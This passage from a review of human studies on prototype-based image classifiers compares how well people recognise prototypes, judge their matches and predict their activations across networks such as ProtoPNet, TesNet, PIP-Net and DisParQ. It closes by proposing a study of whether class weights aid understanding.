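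Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how similar each prototype was to its matched region. For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06).

The ProtoPNet results weakly suggest that people and the network agree, but the data are too sparse to establish this. The rank correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12), so neither was significant. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as agreement here, presumably because they ranked the prototypes from most to least similar. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, for which a correlation weaker than about −0.63 would not be significant. The ProtoTree result is much better evidence for the semantic gap that Hoffmann and colleagues described.

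Participants in *HIVE* applied the rule "this looks like that". According to the paper's supplementary material, they rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes at 2.9 on average for species they judged correct and about 2.0 for species they judged incorrect. They understood how the network was supposed to reason, but used their own sense of similarity.

The experimenters removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, class weights and total evidence from the display and shuffled the prototypes. This was reasonable for collecting independent similarity ratings, because a displayed score would have revealed the network's answer. But because the weights were hidden, the study cannot show whether they help people understand a prototype.

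### Recognisable prototypes with poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset. They also object that people may interpret the steps of a rating scale differently, that the rectangles around prototypes can include regions the network did not respond to, and that HIVE's display hid the activations and grouped prototypes by class.

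Davoodi and colleagues asked whether a prototype shows a relevant, recognisable part, whether the matched region shows the same concept, and whether people can tell which class the network chose. They tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and animals such as cats and dogs. They also included ACE, a method that finds visual concepts but does not classify images. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. They saw the most strongly activated areas marked with outlines that followed their shape, not with rectangles.

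| Method | Prototype acceptable | Matched region similar | Network's class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but found fewer than half of its matches similar. A user therefore can't infer much from a clear picture of a beak about whether the network will match it to other beaks. The low similarity rates, which come from a different study design, also support HIVE's result for ProtoTree, but they would be easier to interpret if Davoodi and colleagues had included randomly paired regions as a control.

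In one of their side observations, TesNet classified about 88 percent of the cat and dog images correctly with only seven prototypes, one per class, although the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. This suggests why poor matches need not reduce accuracy. An image of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if a person would see no resemblance between the image and that prototype.

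Guessing ProtoPNet's class, the task behind the 96 percent result, was much easier than the task behind HIVE's 54.5 percent, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with a class number and its activation as a percentage of the highest one. If six of the ten carried the number 17, a person could answer "17" without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which those ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's decision. The result shows that people can follow the final sum when the network's choice rests on a few prototypes. Repeating the task with the pictures covered would show whether they help.

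ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes. Participants saw three class numbers for each prototype but no weights, so they could not tell how strongly it supported each class. Showing the weights would probably have helped most here, but only with understanding the prototype's role in each class.

### Predicting where a prototype will respond

In *DisParQ* (October 2026), Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues asked people to predict a prototype's location in a new image. DisParQ assigns every image location to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes, which it learns without class labels. They compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, a dictionary of visual concepts named in words.

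Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 people, who each answered 21 questions. Each question showed the patches that most activated a prototype, next to a new image with four marked regions. Participants chose the region that the prototype corresponds to, or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region where the network located the prototype. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Pardyl and colleagues take 25 percent as the chance level.

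| Network | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet (animals and objects) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| PIP-Net | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 | 60.1 |
| CFM | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 51.5 |

People did far better than chance with all three networks, so the patches helped them predict where each prototype would respond. They were still wrong about almost a third of DisParQ's prototypes. The results may also differ between networks partly because each network supplied its own four regions to choose from, and some sets may have been easier to tell apart.

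The same people rated how consistently each prototype's patches showed one visual feature. On birds, they rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but predicted the two about equally well. On PartImageNet, they rated all three networks' prototypes similarly low, but located DisParQ's 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. How consistent a prototype looks to people is therefore a poor guide to whether they can predict its behaviour.

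### Prototypes that people want to split

A person may fail to predict when a prototype will activate because it responds to two different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users correct this in PIP-Net. For each of three datasets, software selected the ten prototypes whose patches seemed most likely to mix concepts, and 18 people examined them. Participants who considered a prototype inconsistent sorted its patches into concept A, concept B and "something else". The software then copied the prototype and trained one version on the A patches and the other on the B patches, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Participants then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent.

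| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

These figures do not show how common mixed prototypes are, because the software picked the worst cases. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, since people judged the result of their own sorting and never saw a random split for comparison.

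The bird prototypes show how annotations can miss what people notice. Michalski and colleagues report an average purity of 0.84 for the selected prototypes before splitting, so most of a prototype's patches contained the same annotated body part. Yet participants called over 90 percent of these prototypes inconsistent. They may have been reacting to colour, which purity ignores. One published example mixes heads and throats of different colours.

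Some prototypes may have no single right name. For the pets, users agreed on only half of the sorting decisions, perhaps because, as Michalski and colleagues suggest, some of these prototypes combine more than two concepts. Two people could then give the same prototype different names, each of which would fit some of its patches.

### What a correct answer shows

Suppose people call a prototype "red beak", but it responds to the beak's shape and ignores its colour. Asking whether they recognise its picture would not reveal the mistake, because they would recognise it. Asking them to pick the right region in a new image would not reveal it either, because the beak is in the same place whatever its colour. They could also guess the network's class correctly despite the mistake if the display included class numbers and activations.

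People's predictions would be wrong only if the new images varied colour and shape separately. For example, people would expect a red beak of a different shape to activate the prototype more than a yellow beak of the same shape, but the yellow beak would activate it more. DisParQ's task comes closest to this test, but it concerns where in one image a prototype responds, not how strongly it responds to different images.

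Choosing the better of two explanations is weaker evidence. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to draw the prototypes of an existing classifier. People saw one explanation based on the classes that activated most strongly and another based on random classes, and chose the one that fitted the image better. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time. But anyone who recognises a tortoise in the image can choose the explanation that shows tortoises without knowing what the classifier responds to.

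Participants in these studies never saw a prototype's class weights. The results are therefore evidence about whether people can interpret pictures and activations, but not about whether weights help them work out what a prototype stands for.

### A study that would test the weights

Li and colleagues' digit network would be a good place to start, because it has only 15 prototypes and everyone knows its ten classes. One group would see each prototype's picture, a second would see the picture with that prototype's weights, and a control group would see the picture with weights from a different prototype. Since raw distances reverse the usual meaning of the weights' signs, the display should state how much each class gains over the others when an image moves closer to the prototype.

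Everyone would name the prototype and then make two kinds of prediction about unseen images. For activations, they would say which of two images lies closer to the prototype. For class scores, they would say which of two digits gains more when an image moves closer to the prototype and its distances to the other prototypes stay the same. The prototype that looks like a 2 would be especially useful, because people who see only its picture would probably say that 2 gains more than 7, when in fact 7 gains more.

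If people with the real weights predicted activations better than the other groups, they would have learned something from the weights about what the prototype responds to. If they did better only on class scores, they would have learned about its role. The weights could also make their activation predictions worse. For example, the weights of García-Cuesta and colleagues' clear 0 favour "other", so a person who relied on them might wrongly expect the prototype to lie close to 7s.

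Another group could make the same predictions after seeing only the written names. This would test the names, since a good name should let someone who has never seen the prototype predict what activates it.

Such a study would need more people per group than HIVE had. In HIVE's distinction task for ProtoPNet, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 140 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Each person in that task judged only four images, so showing each person more images would reduce the number of people needed.
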